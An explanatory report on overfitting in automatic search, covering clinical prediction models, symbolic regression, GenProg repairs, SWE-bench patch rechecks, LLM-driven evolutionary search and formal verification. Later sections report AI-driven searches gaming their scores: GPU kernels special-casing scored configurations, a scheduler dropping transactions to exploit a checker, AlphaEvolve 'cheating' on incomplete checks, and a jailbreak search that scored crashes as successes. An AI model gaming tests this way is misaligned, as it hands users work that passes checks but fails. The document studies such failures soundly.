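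How many patients a method needs depends mainly on the number of events per input variable, where events are patients in the rarer outcome group. Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) measured this by simulation in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*. They enlarged three groups of real patients by copying them and fitted five methods to each enlarged group. They then used each fitted model in turn as the truth and drew new random outcomes from its probabilities, so every method was favoured once, when its own model had generated the outcomes. They fitted all five methods to samples of increasing size, 100 times per size, and tested them on a separate half of the data.

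The main measure was optimism, defined as the AUROC on the fitting data minus the AUROC on the separate half. The table shows how many events per variable were needed to bring optimism below 0.01.

| Patients | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Head and neck cancer | 55 to 127 | 850, and only when a random forest had generated the outcomes |
| Traumatic brain injury | 18 to 23 | 163, under the same condition |
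| Minor head injury | 14 to 28, for three of the five ways of generating outcomes | Never reached |

These figures are a stronger reason to distrust a random forest's training score than to avoid random forests. The trees can nearly memorise the patients they were trained on, but a held-out test makes the training score unnecessary. On the held-out half, random forests and logistic regression performed similarly. The finding about neural networks matters more in practice, because they needed far more events than logistic regression before their AUROC on new patients levelled off.

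A calculator with 12 inputs needs 600 events to reach 50 events per variable. If 7.6% of patients have the outcome, as in the minor head injury data, reaching 600 events takes about 7,900 patients, and a method that needs ten times as many events would take 79,000. The median study in the 2019 review had eight events per variable, so most of those studies were too small even for logistic regression, and their results may not apply to a national database with millions of records.

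Rules such as "50 events per variable" are crude, because the number required varied several-fold between the three groups of patients. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* proposes simulating the planned study instead. The analyst assumes a plausible true model, generates artificial patients from it, and finds the sample size at which the intended method performs well enough. The example runs the calculation separately for several forms of logistic regression, for random forests and for boosted trees.

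### How genetic programming builds a formula

Logistic regression requires the analyst to choose the form of the model in advance. Symbolic regression searches for both the form and its constants, usually by genetic programming, an evolutionary method that John Koza developed. Peña-Reyes and Sipper (2000) explain how it works in *Evolutionary computation in medicine*.

The program stores each formula as an expression tree. For (A × B)/(2 + C), the division sits at the top, with one branch for A × B and another for 2 + C. The user specifies which operations may appear at the branching points and which variables and constants may appear at the ends. Every operation must accept any value that a branch can produce, so that rearranging branches always gives a valid formula. The search then proceeds as follows:

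1. Create a population of random trees.
2. Score each tree by its error on the training cases.
3. Select parents, favouring those with low error. In a common version, the program draws ten trees at random and the best of them reproduces.
4. Apply crossover, which cuts a random branch from each of two parents and swaps them. If (A × B)/(2 + C) exchanges its branch 2 + C for the branch B × C of A − B × C, the children are (A × B)/(B × C) and A − (2 + C).
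5. Apply mutation to a few trees, replacing a random branch with a new random one.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the new population, until the error is low enough or time runs out.

Many recent programs also tune the constants in each formula by ordinary optimisation.

The child formula (A × B)/(B × C) equals A/C wherever B isn't zero, so it contains needless code. The extra B's don't affect the error, so selection on error alone doesn't remove them. Crossover can keep adding more, and the trees then grow without improving, use up memory and slow the search. Most programs limit the depth of trees, but Peña-Reyes and Sipper note that such limits also reduce the variety available to the search.

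A small edit to a formula can change its output greatly. Bakurov, Haut and Banzhaf (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Genetic Programming*, give the example of replacing the minus sign in x₁ + x₂ − x₃ with a multiplication sign. For inputs of 10, 20 and 30, the result changes from 0 to 610. A slight change to the weights of a logistic regression has no comparable effect.

### Accuracy of evolved formulas on tables of data

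Orzechowski, La Cava and Moore (2018), in *Where are we now?*, compared four genetic programming methods with ten established methods on 94 prediction problems, each with fewer than 3,000 cases. The established methods ranged from linear regression to XGBoost, a boosted-tree program that adds small decision trees one after another, each built to correct the errors of those before it. Each method was tuned on three quarters of the cases and tested on the rest, ten times per problem.

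An evolutionary method called EPLEX had the best average ranking on the test cases. To select parents, it goes through the training cases in random order and discards the formulas that are not close to the best on each, rather than averaging each formula's errors. EPLEX ranked slightly ahead of XGBoost, but the differences between EPLEX, boosted trees and a neural network were not statistically significant. EPLEX needed to score a million formulas per run to achieve this ranking, and with 100,000 it was significantly worse than XGBoost. Another evolutionary method fell from eighth place on the training cases to 13th on the test cases, a sign of overfitting. The evolutionary methods took between ten and a thousand times as long as the nearest competitor, although each was at a disadvantage because it ran on a single processor thread.

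Linear regression did much worse than boosted trees here, whereas logistic regression performed about as well as machine learning in the fair clinical comparisons. Noise in clinical outcomes may explain part of this contrast, and the choice of problems may explain more. *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021) extended the comparison to 14 symbolic regression methods and seven machine learning methods on 252 problems, a collection known as SRBench. *SRBench++* summarises the result as showing that recent genetic programming methods did best on real-world tabular data. But *Call for Action* (Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of the problems without a known formula were variations on one family of artificial datasets.

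Test problems for symbolic regression have often been easy or unrepresentative. Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2018), in *Analysing Symbolic Regression Benchmarks under a Meta-Learning Approach*, examined 63 datasets from papers at a leading conference on evolutionary computation and found most of them very similar, typically with only one or two inputs. They also cite earlier work on artificial problems with widely varying outcomes, where linear regression, or even always predicting the average, did at least as well as the evolved formulas. Imai Aldeia and colleagues cite a test of 12 symbolic methods on 28 datasets from cosmology and particle astrophysics, where most did poorly.

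Evolved formulas may have an advantage on small datasets. *Introduction to using symbolic regression for interpretable machine learning in healthcare* (Ferguson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Wilstrup and Kasak in which symbolic regression outperformed classical regression and tree-based models across 240 datasets of at most 250 cases. Wilstrup and Kasak helped to develop a symbolic regression program, so a replication by people without a competing product would be valuable.

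None of these benchmarks includes pretrained tabular models such as TabPFN. These neural networks are trained in advance on many artificial tables and then make predictions for a new table without further training. They are designed for small datasets, so the data needs that van der Ploeg and colleagues measured for ordinary neural networks may not apply to them.

### Recovering known laws

The 2025 edition of SRBench tested 25 symbolic methods on 24 datasets, with 30 runs of each method per dataset. Each run had up to six hours for tuning and one hour for training. No method was best everywhere. Most of the leading methods optimised the constants in their formulas. On some problems, some of the weaker methods did no better than predicting the average.

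These rankings are optimistic because they use whichever of the 30 runs did best on the test cases, and a user who doesn't know the answers can't choose a run that way. In the earlier edition, each program could use its own measure of formula complexity, so the figures can't be compared, as *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) points out. The 2025 edition counts the variables, constants and operations in every formula the same way.

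The benchmark compares the evolved formulas with an accepted law or empirical relationship for 12 of the datasets. For four of these, the table gives the formula that came closest to the accepted one in size and accuracy. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that a formula explains. The researchers rescaled all variables to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Relationship | Cases | Evolved formula | R² |
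|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of pulsating stars and their period P (Leavitt) | 26 | −0.94 · log P | 0.97 |
| Speed of galaxies and their distance D (Hubble) | 32 | 0.090 + D | 0.86 |
| Orbital period of planets and their distance a (Kepler) | 6 | 1.98 · tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Gravitational force between masses m₁ and m₂ (Newton) | 30 | 0.34 · m₁ / (0.83m₂ − 0.09/m₁) + 1.13 | 0.90 |

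Imai Aldeia and colleagues count only the Leavitt formula as a successful recovery of a law. The Hubble formula is close, and its modest R² reflects noise in the original measurements. A longer formula could score higher on the Hubble data by fitting that noise.

The formula for Kepler's data fits almost perfectly but is wrong. Because tanh levels off at 1, the predicted period can never be more than 2.76 standard deviations above the average, whereas in Kepler's law the period grows without limit as distance increases. Uranus, which Kepler did not know about, has a period of 84 years, about seven standard deviations above the average of the six planets he knew. The test could hardly have exposed the error, because it used only one or two of the six planets, a quarter of the data.

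### Standard errors after a search

A regression program prints a standard error beside each coefficient. For a straight line, y = a + bx, the fitted slope is a weighted sum of the outcomes:

b = Σ wᵢyᵢ, with wᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

If the outcomes vary independently around the line with standard deviation σ, the variance of b is σ²Σwᵢ². Its square root is the standard error:

σ / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

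The analyst estimates σ from the scatter around the line and calculates a 95% confidence interval as b plus or minus about two standard errors. The derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers that depend only on the inputs, so it fails if the analyst used the outcomes to choose which input to use. Logistic regression has a similar formula that works in large samples.

Suppose there are 100 candidate inputs, independent of one another and unrelated to the outcome, and the analyst reports only the strongest. Its estimated slope will typically be about 2.7 standard errors from zero, and 99.4% of the time its 95% interval will exclude the true value, zero. Selection inflates this coefficient in the same way that it inflates the best of many test scores.

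Genetic programming searches far more widely. A modest run with 1,000 trees and 50 generations scores 50,000 formulas. A user can compute standard errors for the final formula's constants as if the formula had been chosen in advance, but these standard errors would not account for the search and would usually be too small.

A standard error describes how much a number would vary from sample to sample, but an evolved constant may not exist in the next sample's formula. If one group of patients leads to a logarithm and another to a tanh curve, there is no common constant to compare. Ferguson and colleagues warn that small changes in the training data can produce very different formulas, and they list formal inference as future work. They also describe a Bayesian version of symbolic regression that assigns probabilities to many possible formulas, so its uncertainty covers the form as well as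 the constants. That uncertainty depends on the prior beliefs and on how thoroughly the program explores the alternatives.

Several procedures can recover part of what is lost when a formula is chosen by search. Repeating the search on the same data with different random numbers shows how much the result depends on chance in the search. It doesn't show how much the result depends on which patients were in the sample, so 30 runs could all produce the same wrong formula.

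The bootstrap estimates how much the results depend on which patients were sampled. The analyst draws a new dataset of the same size from the original patients, with replacement, reruns the entire search, and repeats this perhaps 200 times. The constants may not match across runs, but every formula gives a prediction for the same patient, and the spread of those predictions roughly measures uncertainty. The analyst can also count how often each input appears in the formulas. Christodoulou and colleagues stress that resampling has to repeat every modelling step. Resampling only the constants of the final formula would hide the effect of the search. If each run took SRBench's limit of seven hours, 200 repetitions would take 1,400 hours of computing. Intervals built from the predictions have no general coverage guarantee after such a search, and copies of one patient can end up on both sides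 of an internal validation split.

The cleanest repair is to fix the form of the formula once the search has finished, then re-estimate its constants on patients the search never used. Because the form doesn't depend on those patients' outcomes, the usual standard errors are valid under the usual assumptions. An analyst with 2,000 patients could use half for the search and half for estimation, which makes the standard errors about 1.4 times as large as they would be with all 2,000. The new intervals describe only the uncertainty in the constants that make this formula fit best, so they might be very narrow even if the formula is wrong.

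### Analysts who choose by hand

A defender of evolved formulas can reply that regression rarely meets the textbook conditions either. In 41 of the 71 studies that Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed, researchers used the data to select variables before fitting any model. In 20, they divided continuous measurements into categories for the logistic regression. If researchers try several cut-offs for "old age" and keep the one that best separates the patients, they have carried out a search that the reported standard errors don't account for.

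This reply is correct about much published work. It implies that the advantage comes from specifying the model in advance, so regression has it only when the analyst does this. An automatic search is in one respect easier to correct than a human one, because the program can repeat it on 200 resampled datasets. An analyst who has seen the data can't forget them and choose afresh, and may not remember every option that seemed unpromising.

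Regression still has the practical advantage that it can be specified in advance. A doctor can name ten plausible inputs before seeing any outcomes and accept whatever coefficients result. Specifying an evolved formula in advance would mean writing down the formula itself, which would make the search unnecessary.

### Whether a readable formula is safer

The main argument for evolved formulas in medicine is that people can read them. According to Ferguson and colleagues, a formula that contradicts established knowledge can reveal a problem in the training data before anyone uses the formula on patients. The evolved formula for gravity, for example, has an R² of 0.90, but a physicist would reject it at a glance because it leaves out the distance between the two bodies. It also divides by almost zero when both masses are about a third of a standard deviation above average, and would then predict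 an enormous force. The same faults could go unnoticed in a neural network.

The physicist can reject the formula because the right one is already known. Most clinical predictions have no known law to compare with, and a wrong formula can look reasonable. Ferguson and colleagues note that many different models often achieve nearly the best possible accuracy on a given dataset. This makes it easier to find a readable model, but it also makes a good fit weak evidence that the formula describes the real mechanism.

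Even a short formula can behave in ways that are hard to see. Bakurov and colleagues show two evolved formulas with similar accuracy on the training data, one smooth and the other with abrupt changes between the data points. Their method makes small random changes to the inputs and constants during the search and penalises formulas whose error changes a lot as a result. It produced smaller trees without reducing accuracy on new cases from real-world problems. Two formulas can also look unrelated but be equivalent. Ferguson and colleagues give an example where one version uses cosines and the other uses only powers and square roots, and it takes some mathematics to recognise that they agree.

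Readability could make a system less safe if it leads people to check less. Ferguson and colleagues warn that simple-looking equations can mislead users and create unwarranted trust. They favour wider use of symbolic regression in medicine but describe its value over other machine learning methods as unproven. To show that readable formulas are safer, researchers would need to give doctors readable and unreadable models of equal accuracy, put deliberate faults in some of them, and count how many faults the doctors catch. The experiment should also include logistic regression, because its weighted sum is at least as easy to read as most evolved formulas.

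Simple algebra can prove properties of short formulas, and this benefit doesn't depend on a reader's impression of them. An invented risk score for adults who weigh at least 30 kg might be 0.03 × age + 40/(weight − 20). The denominator is never below 10, so the second term always lies between 0 and 4. The score also always rises with age. Proving similar facts about a neural network may take a verifier and hours of computing. Developers can also build such requirements into the search for a formula. *Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators* describes genetic programming that uses counterexamples to steer formulas towards properties the user has specified. Algebra also proves that the invented score always gives a heavier patient a lower score than a lighter one of the same age, but only patient data can show whether heavier patients are actually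 at lower risk.

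## How reliable programs found by automatic search are

Symbolic regression produces a single formula, but automatic search can also write whole programs with loops, branches and memory. Any such search keeps the programs that score best on only the inputs and requirements that somebody thought to include. A program can therefore pass every test and still fail on an input or violate a requirement that was left out.

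The arithmetic resembles that of screening for a rare disease. Suppose that one in a million of the programs a search can generate is correct, and that one in 10,000 is wrong but happens to pass all the tests. The tests reject 99.99% of wrong programs and never reject a correct one. Even so, among the programs that pass, the wrong ones outnumber the correct ones by 100 to 1. If c is the share of candidates that are correct and w the share that are wrong but pass, then

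P(correct | passes every test) = c / (c + w)

The result here is about 1%. Real searches don't pick candidates at random, but a correct program scores no higher than a wrong one that passes the same tests. Human programmers usually know what the program is for and try to achieve it, so c is much higher for their work, and passing the same tests leaves less doubt that it is correct.

More tests reduce w, but many programs have only a few. For a 200-bit program that passes nine tests, the Occam bound allows an error rate of 100%. The bound also assumes that the tests are drawn at random from the operational profile, but programmers usually choose them by hand.

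### From genetic programming to coding models

Koza's genetic programming, which became widely known in the early 1990s, can evolve programs as well as formulas. Roland Olsson's ADATE (Automatic Design of Algorithms Through Evolution), from the same decade, writes programs in a small functional language and can invent recursive helper functions. The user supplies sample inputs and a function that grades the outputs. ADATE keeps a larger program only if it scores better than the smaller ones already found. This preference for short programs discourages memorising the samples, but ADATE can still keep a program that violates a requirement the grading function leaves out.

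FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, replaced random edits with a language model that rewrites the best programs found so far. AlphaEvolve succeeded it in 2025. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. FunSearch evolved one function of up to 20 lines and used millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to several hundred lines, needs only thousands of samples, and can spend hours evaluating a candidate. Coding agents, which edit software and run its tests until they pass, search in a similar way, but they usually revise one program instead of a population of them. All these systems depend on the quality of the score, and longer programs can contain more behaviour that no test checks.

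### GenProg's 55 repairs

GenProg uses genetic programming to repair faulty software. It starts from a program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It creates patches, mainly to the code that runs during the failing tests, by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the program. It chooses which patches to recombine using a weighted count of the tests they pass, and it stops when one passes them all. GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs.

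Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined these repairs and those of two related systems, RSRepair (which searches at random) and AE (which searches in a fixed order). They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output on every test, and correct if the patch removed the defect.

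| System | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

GenProg's developers published 414 patches, of which 110 were plausible and 5 of those were correct. GenProg accepted the other 304 because of faults in the test scripts. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, and ignored its output. For PHP, a programming language, the patched version ran the test script itself, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

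Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program. Typically, only one test used the faulty feature, and the patch removed or disabled the feature instead of fixing it. One libtiff patch deleted a faulty safety check, which reopened a known security hole that could let a remote attacker run code.

Qi and colleagues then wrote Kali, a much simpler system that only deletes functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, at least as many as any of the other systems. On this benchmark, GenProg's evolutionary search therefore gave no advantage over systematic deletion.

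They also repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. One reason it found no correct patches is that the broken program usually failed only one test, so its score was already nearly perfect and couldn't guide the search. Another is that GenProg could not generate most of the patches needed. According to *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016), the correct patches that later systems found for these defects were outside GenProg's search space. Better tests made GenProg safer, since no patch is better than a wrong one, but they didn't help it find correct patches.

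The researchers published a failing test for each patch they judged wrong, so anyone can check those judgments. Readers might otherwise suspect bias, because some of the same researchers had developed competing repair systems.

### Testing repaired programs on unseen cases

The direct remedy is to hold back some tests, as developers of prediction models hold back some patients' data. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) did this in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* with 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students wrote for a first course in C. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the requirements, and a tool generated the other to exercise every branch of a model solution.

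GenProg found a patch for 60% of the 778 program versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. Every patch passed all the tests used to create it, but the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 69%. Random search did about equally well, with a median of 75% and a mean of 72%. When a program had passed most of its tests before the repair, the repair was as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

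Patches also passed fewer held-out tests when the search used only a fraction of the instructor's tests. They generalised much worse when the search used the machine-generated tests and the patches were checked against the instructor's, even though the generated tests covered every branch. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that a test suite can guide a search safely.

The students also overfitted, and GenProg did no worse. But the students were beginners, and the model solutions for their programs have 13 to 24 lines, so the comparison doesn't show that automatic repair matches professional work.

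Benchmarks for writing programs from scratch can use the same safeguard. Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector's 2015 suite of 29 introductory programming problems counts a run as successful only if the resulting program also passes every case in a set withheld from the search.

When language models search for programs, the results still need testing on cases the search has not used. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes searches in which Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote programs for graphics processors. The search scored each program on known configurations, such as input sizes, and kept it only if it beat the best so far. At the end, the researchers scored the winner once on a configuration that the search had never used. Nobody had asked the models to exploit the score, but some programs contained branches for particular configurations, and others suited only inputs with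 the same statistics as the scored ones. When the researchers told a model the held-out configuration, its program could include that configuration as another special case.

### Language-model code that passed its tests

SWE-bench, the best-known test of coding agents, gives them real bug reports and judges their patches with tests from the same project. Developers wrote those tests to confirm one particular fix, so they can accept a wrong patch or reject a correct one.

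Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong depend on how thoroughly researchers check them. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes a recheck of three agents on SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed subset of the benchmark's tasks. Running all of each project's existing tests showed that 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. A tool that compared each patch with the developers' repair found different behaviour in 29.6%, though a difference isn't always an error. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches from an older agent based on GPT-4, in which 12.75% were incorrect but had passed.

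In the largest recheck, *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied stronger tests to 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the same benchmark and rejected 2,184 (19.8%). In one task, the original test used only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they left out a conversion that other kinds of password needed. If a fifth of an agent's passing patches are wrong, a published score of 75% means the agent solved 60% of the tasks.

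*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports a lower figure of 5.3%, the share of tasks in SWE-bench Verified that agents can pass without fixing the fault. The 19.8% is a share of patches, and the rechecks used different tests, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

Even the highest of these estimated error rates is far below that of GenProg, where 105 of 110 plausible patches were wrong. The share of plausible patches that were correct, c / (c + w), was about 5% for GenProg and about 80% for the recent agents. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, but it suggests that language models propose correct patches far more often than random edits do. An error rate of one in five is still much too high to justify deploying safety-related code just because it passed the project's tests.

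Agents also write their own tests while they work. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures the quality of these tests with 619 tasks and 82,579 patches already labeled correct or incorrect. A test has to accept the correct patches as well as reject the incorrect ones, because a test that always fails would reject every incorrect patch and still be useless. If the same model writes both the code and the tests and misunderstands the requirement, both can contain the same mistake, so the tests pass incorrect code.

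### Rankings that change with the number of runs

Evolutionary searches depend on chance, so two runs of the same method can end with very different programs. Researchers often compare methods after only one to three runs of each. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, tested whether such comparisons are reliable. They ran three search strategies (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 iterations for each strategy on each task. The language model GPT-5 mini proposed all the programs.

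From these runs, they calculated the score a user should expect after launching k runs and keeping the best program. If M₁ to M₄₀ are the best scores of the 40 runs in ascending order, the expected score is

Σ Mⱼ · C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(40, k)

where the sum runs over j from k to 40, and the fraction is the probability that run j is the best of k runs drawn at random. The top run has a weight of 2.5% when k is 1 and 100% when k is 40. A strategy with erratic results therefore gains more from extra runs than a consistent one does.

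The table gives the results for two of the tasks. The Cloudcast task is to copy data between cloud regions cheaply, and its scores are in thousandths. The other task is to order database transactions so that they finish quickly. Higher scores are better in both.

| Strategy | Cloudcast, 1 run | Cloudcast, 40 runs | Transactions, 1 run | Transactions, 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 | 4,255 | 4,386 |
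| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 | 4,229 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 | 4,766 | 21,277 |

On Cloudcast, EvoX was the worst strategy with one run and the best with 40. More iterations did not always help, since AdaEvolve reached its best transaction score after 40 of the 200 iterations.

AdaEvolve's score of 21,277 was more than four times any earlier result, but it was worthless because the winning program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload. The checker confirmed that no transaction appeared twice, but not that every transaction appeared. OpenEvolve's best program used the same gap to a lesser extent, dropping about 45 transactions from one of three workloads. EvoX's best program was the only one that scheduled every transaction, and it scored lowest.

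Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the one-transaction trick. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, below either rival's average. The exploit would then explain AdaEvolve's lead both with one run and with 40. Oved and colleagues see an advantage in many runs, because they expose a faulty checker that one run would probably miss. But somebody has to read the winning program to notice the fault. If a user looks only at the score, a longer search makes them more likely to choose an exploit.

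In a second paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues examined whether evolution was responsible for the good scores. They replayed 600 runs and counted the text that the language model had processed. When the number of proposed programs was equal, the model had processed about six times as much text for evolution as for independent sampling, in which it writes each program afresh. With equal amounts of text and the exploits removed, evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on one task, it was ahead by 23% to 28%.

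### Search scores and test scores for evolved detectors

Some evolved programs make predictions, so developers can compare the score that guided the search with accuracy on new data. In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve short programs that estimate whether another language model's factual claim is false. The programs use the probabilities that the other model gave to each word. The search scored candidates by AUROC on questions from one dataset, PopQA. The researchers then shortlisted 30 programs by results on a validation set and tested them on held-out PopQA questions and eight other datasets.

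For two of these programs, the researchers also fitted a logistic regression to the same inputs. The averages in the last column come from their published figures.

| Method | PopQA, search data | PopQA, held out | Average of eight other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program, best of 30 on the tests | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression on its inputs | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Evolved program, middle of the 30 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
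| Logistic regression on its inputs | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Scores fall by only about 0.01 from search data to held-out data, so these programs overfitted very little. Scores fall further on the other datasets, partly because the questions are harder, but the best evolved programs still beat the strongest hand-designed method on six of the nine datasets. The paper suggests that evolved weights transfer slightly better to new datasets than fitted ones. Its figures support this for the best program, but for the middle program the fitted weights transfer better. The middle program's result is more representative because nobody chose that program for its test score.

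The programs did less well when the task changed. Seleznyov and colleagues used them to rank whole answers, including summaries and translations, by quality. On a scale where random ranking scores 0 and perfect ranking 100, the best claim-checking program scored 54.3, and the simple method the search had started from scored 54.4. Several other evolved programs scored between 50 and 53.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report a larger gap between search scores and test results. The Google DeepMind researchers wanted a classifier that needed little compute and used Gemini's internal activity to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, starting from a standard one. The weighted error on test data, which penalises false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily, fell from 3.53% to 2.53%. This improvement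 was smaller than the search scores had led the researchers to expect. They attribute part of the difference to luck, because a design could score well just by starting from favourable random weights. Averaging over several training runs per design reduced the problem.

The evolved design also did worse than the original on some kinds of prompts, which the overall error doesn't show. The search score left out long harmless prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. The evolved design missed 11.3% of known jailbreaks, while the original missed 2.4%. On long harmless prompts, false alarms rose from 0% to 1.7%. But the evolved design did better on newly written jailbreaks, missing 28% instead of 43%, so leaving prompts out of the score didn't always make the results on them worse. Designs the researchers developed by hand had about the same overall error as the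 evolved one.

In another experiment, Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find prompts that got past Gemini's defences. Some of the winning prompts were so long that they crashed the server, and the score counted a missing reply as a success. The researchers changed the score to count missing replies as failures.

### Checks that leave no gap

Sometimes a finite calculation can settle whether a program is right for every possible input. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best comparable method, from 1969, needed 49. Any such procedure consists of three tables of coefficients, u, v and w. It is correct for all matrices exactly when

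Σ uᵣᵢ · vᵣⱼ · wᵣₖ = Tᵢⱼₖ for all i, j and k from 1 to 16

The sum runs over the 48 multiplications, indexed by r. Tᵢⱼₖ is 1 if entry i of the first matrix times entry j of the second belongs in entry k of the result, and 0 otherwise. A computer can check all 16³ = 4,096 equations exactly in about 0.7 milliseconds, according to *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). If they all hold, the tables are correct, whether they came from a mathematician, an evolutionary search or a guess.

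The check has to be complete, though. Georgiev and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and encountered what they call a "cheating phenomenon". For example, if a function had to be positive everywhere but the checker looked only at selected points, the search could find a function that was positive at those points but not between them.

A proof can close such gaps. One of the 67 problems is to find small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a space with finitely many points. The size of the space depends on a prime number. AlphaEvolve's score covered only a selection of primes, so a good score didn't guarantee that a construction would work for all the others. For one construction in three dimensions, a second AI system, Deep Think, wrote a general proof, and a third, AlphaProof, turned it into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. The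 proof in four dimensions was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

Most engineering problems have no such check. In examples from Liu and colleagues, testing a fast-charging method on a real battery cell takes about four days, and simulating a network design takes 11 to 27 hours. Developers may instead use a quick model to predict the result, but a search can then favor candidates that the model scores too highly. In one experiment, a search for brighter fluorescent proteins relied on a fixed predictor. As the search moved away from the proteins used to train the predictor, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9. Liu and colleagues' system, Janus, uses predictions only to choose which candidates to test next, and accepts no candidate without a real evaluation.

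### Verified code and wrong specifications

For ordinary software, a formal specification plays the role of the matrix equations. It states precisely what the output must satisfy for every permitted input, and a verifier checks a proof that the code meets it. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, Verus verifies Rust programs, and Lean requires more explicit proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) and *AlgoVeri* (2026) measured how often language models, given a specification, could write code that passes verification.

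| Benchmark | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A benchmark for vericoding*, with different tasks in each language | 82.2% | 44.2% | 26.8% |
| *AlgoVeri*, with the same 77 classical algorithms in each | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

The difference between the rows shows how much such rates depend on the tasks. The rates also go out of date quickly. On DafnyBench, where a model only has to restore missing hints in a proof, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in September 2025. All these figures predate the strongest models of late 2026 and probably understate what is now possible.

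A 7.8% success rate here is very different from 7.8% accuracy on medical scans, because the verifier rejects the model's code when it fails, leaving the user without a program but not misled. A successful proof is also just as strong however many attempts failed before it. With an incomplete test suite, by contrast, trying more programs makes it more likely that one will pass by luck.

The specification can still be wrong. Suppose it requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order:

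output[i] ≤ output[j] whenever i < j

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and a verifier will prove it correct. The specification must add that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. The checker for transaction schedules lacked a similar requirement. If somebody had turned that checker into a formal specification, the scheduler that ran one transaction in 100 could have been proved correct.

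Benchmarks that supply the specification leave out the risk that it is faulty. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that DafnyBench doesn't fully test whether models can repair a faulty specification. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) is closer to practice because it gives models problems in plain language. Without further help, most of the seven open-weight models tested produced no verified program for any of 11 problems. The best, Gemma 4-31B, succeeded on six, with up to five attempts at each. Even a success is weaker evidence that the program is correct when the model writes its own specification, because it can make the specification too easy to satisfy.

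A specification is easier to check than a program if the specification is much shorter. People can also test it on outputs they know are wrong, such as the empty list, to see whether it rejects them. But nobody can write a formal specification of which photographs show a melanoma. For systems that read scans or recognise pedestrians, a proof can therefore cover only side conditions, not whether the system's answers are correct.

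### An evolved antenna that passed ordinary tests

Engineers accepted one evolved design for use in space without special rules for such designs. NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission on 22 March 2006. The NASA document *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes how two evolutionary algorithms designed antennas for them. The algorithms differed in how they represented an antenna's shape and how they scored it.

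Lohn, Hornby and colleagues built the best antenna from each evolutionary algorithm. In a 2003 preprint, they compared the measured performance of these antennas with that of a conventional helical antenna from the mission's contractor. The evolved prototype then had to go through flight-qualification testing like any other part.

During those tests, NASA changed the mission's requirements. The designs had evolved to meet the old ones, so the team adjusted the algorithms, mostly by changing how they scored designs, and ran them again. Within a month they had built and tested two new antennas, according to Tech Briefs. NASA approved one and installed flight-qualified copies on the spacecraft. The mission completed its planned 90 days.

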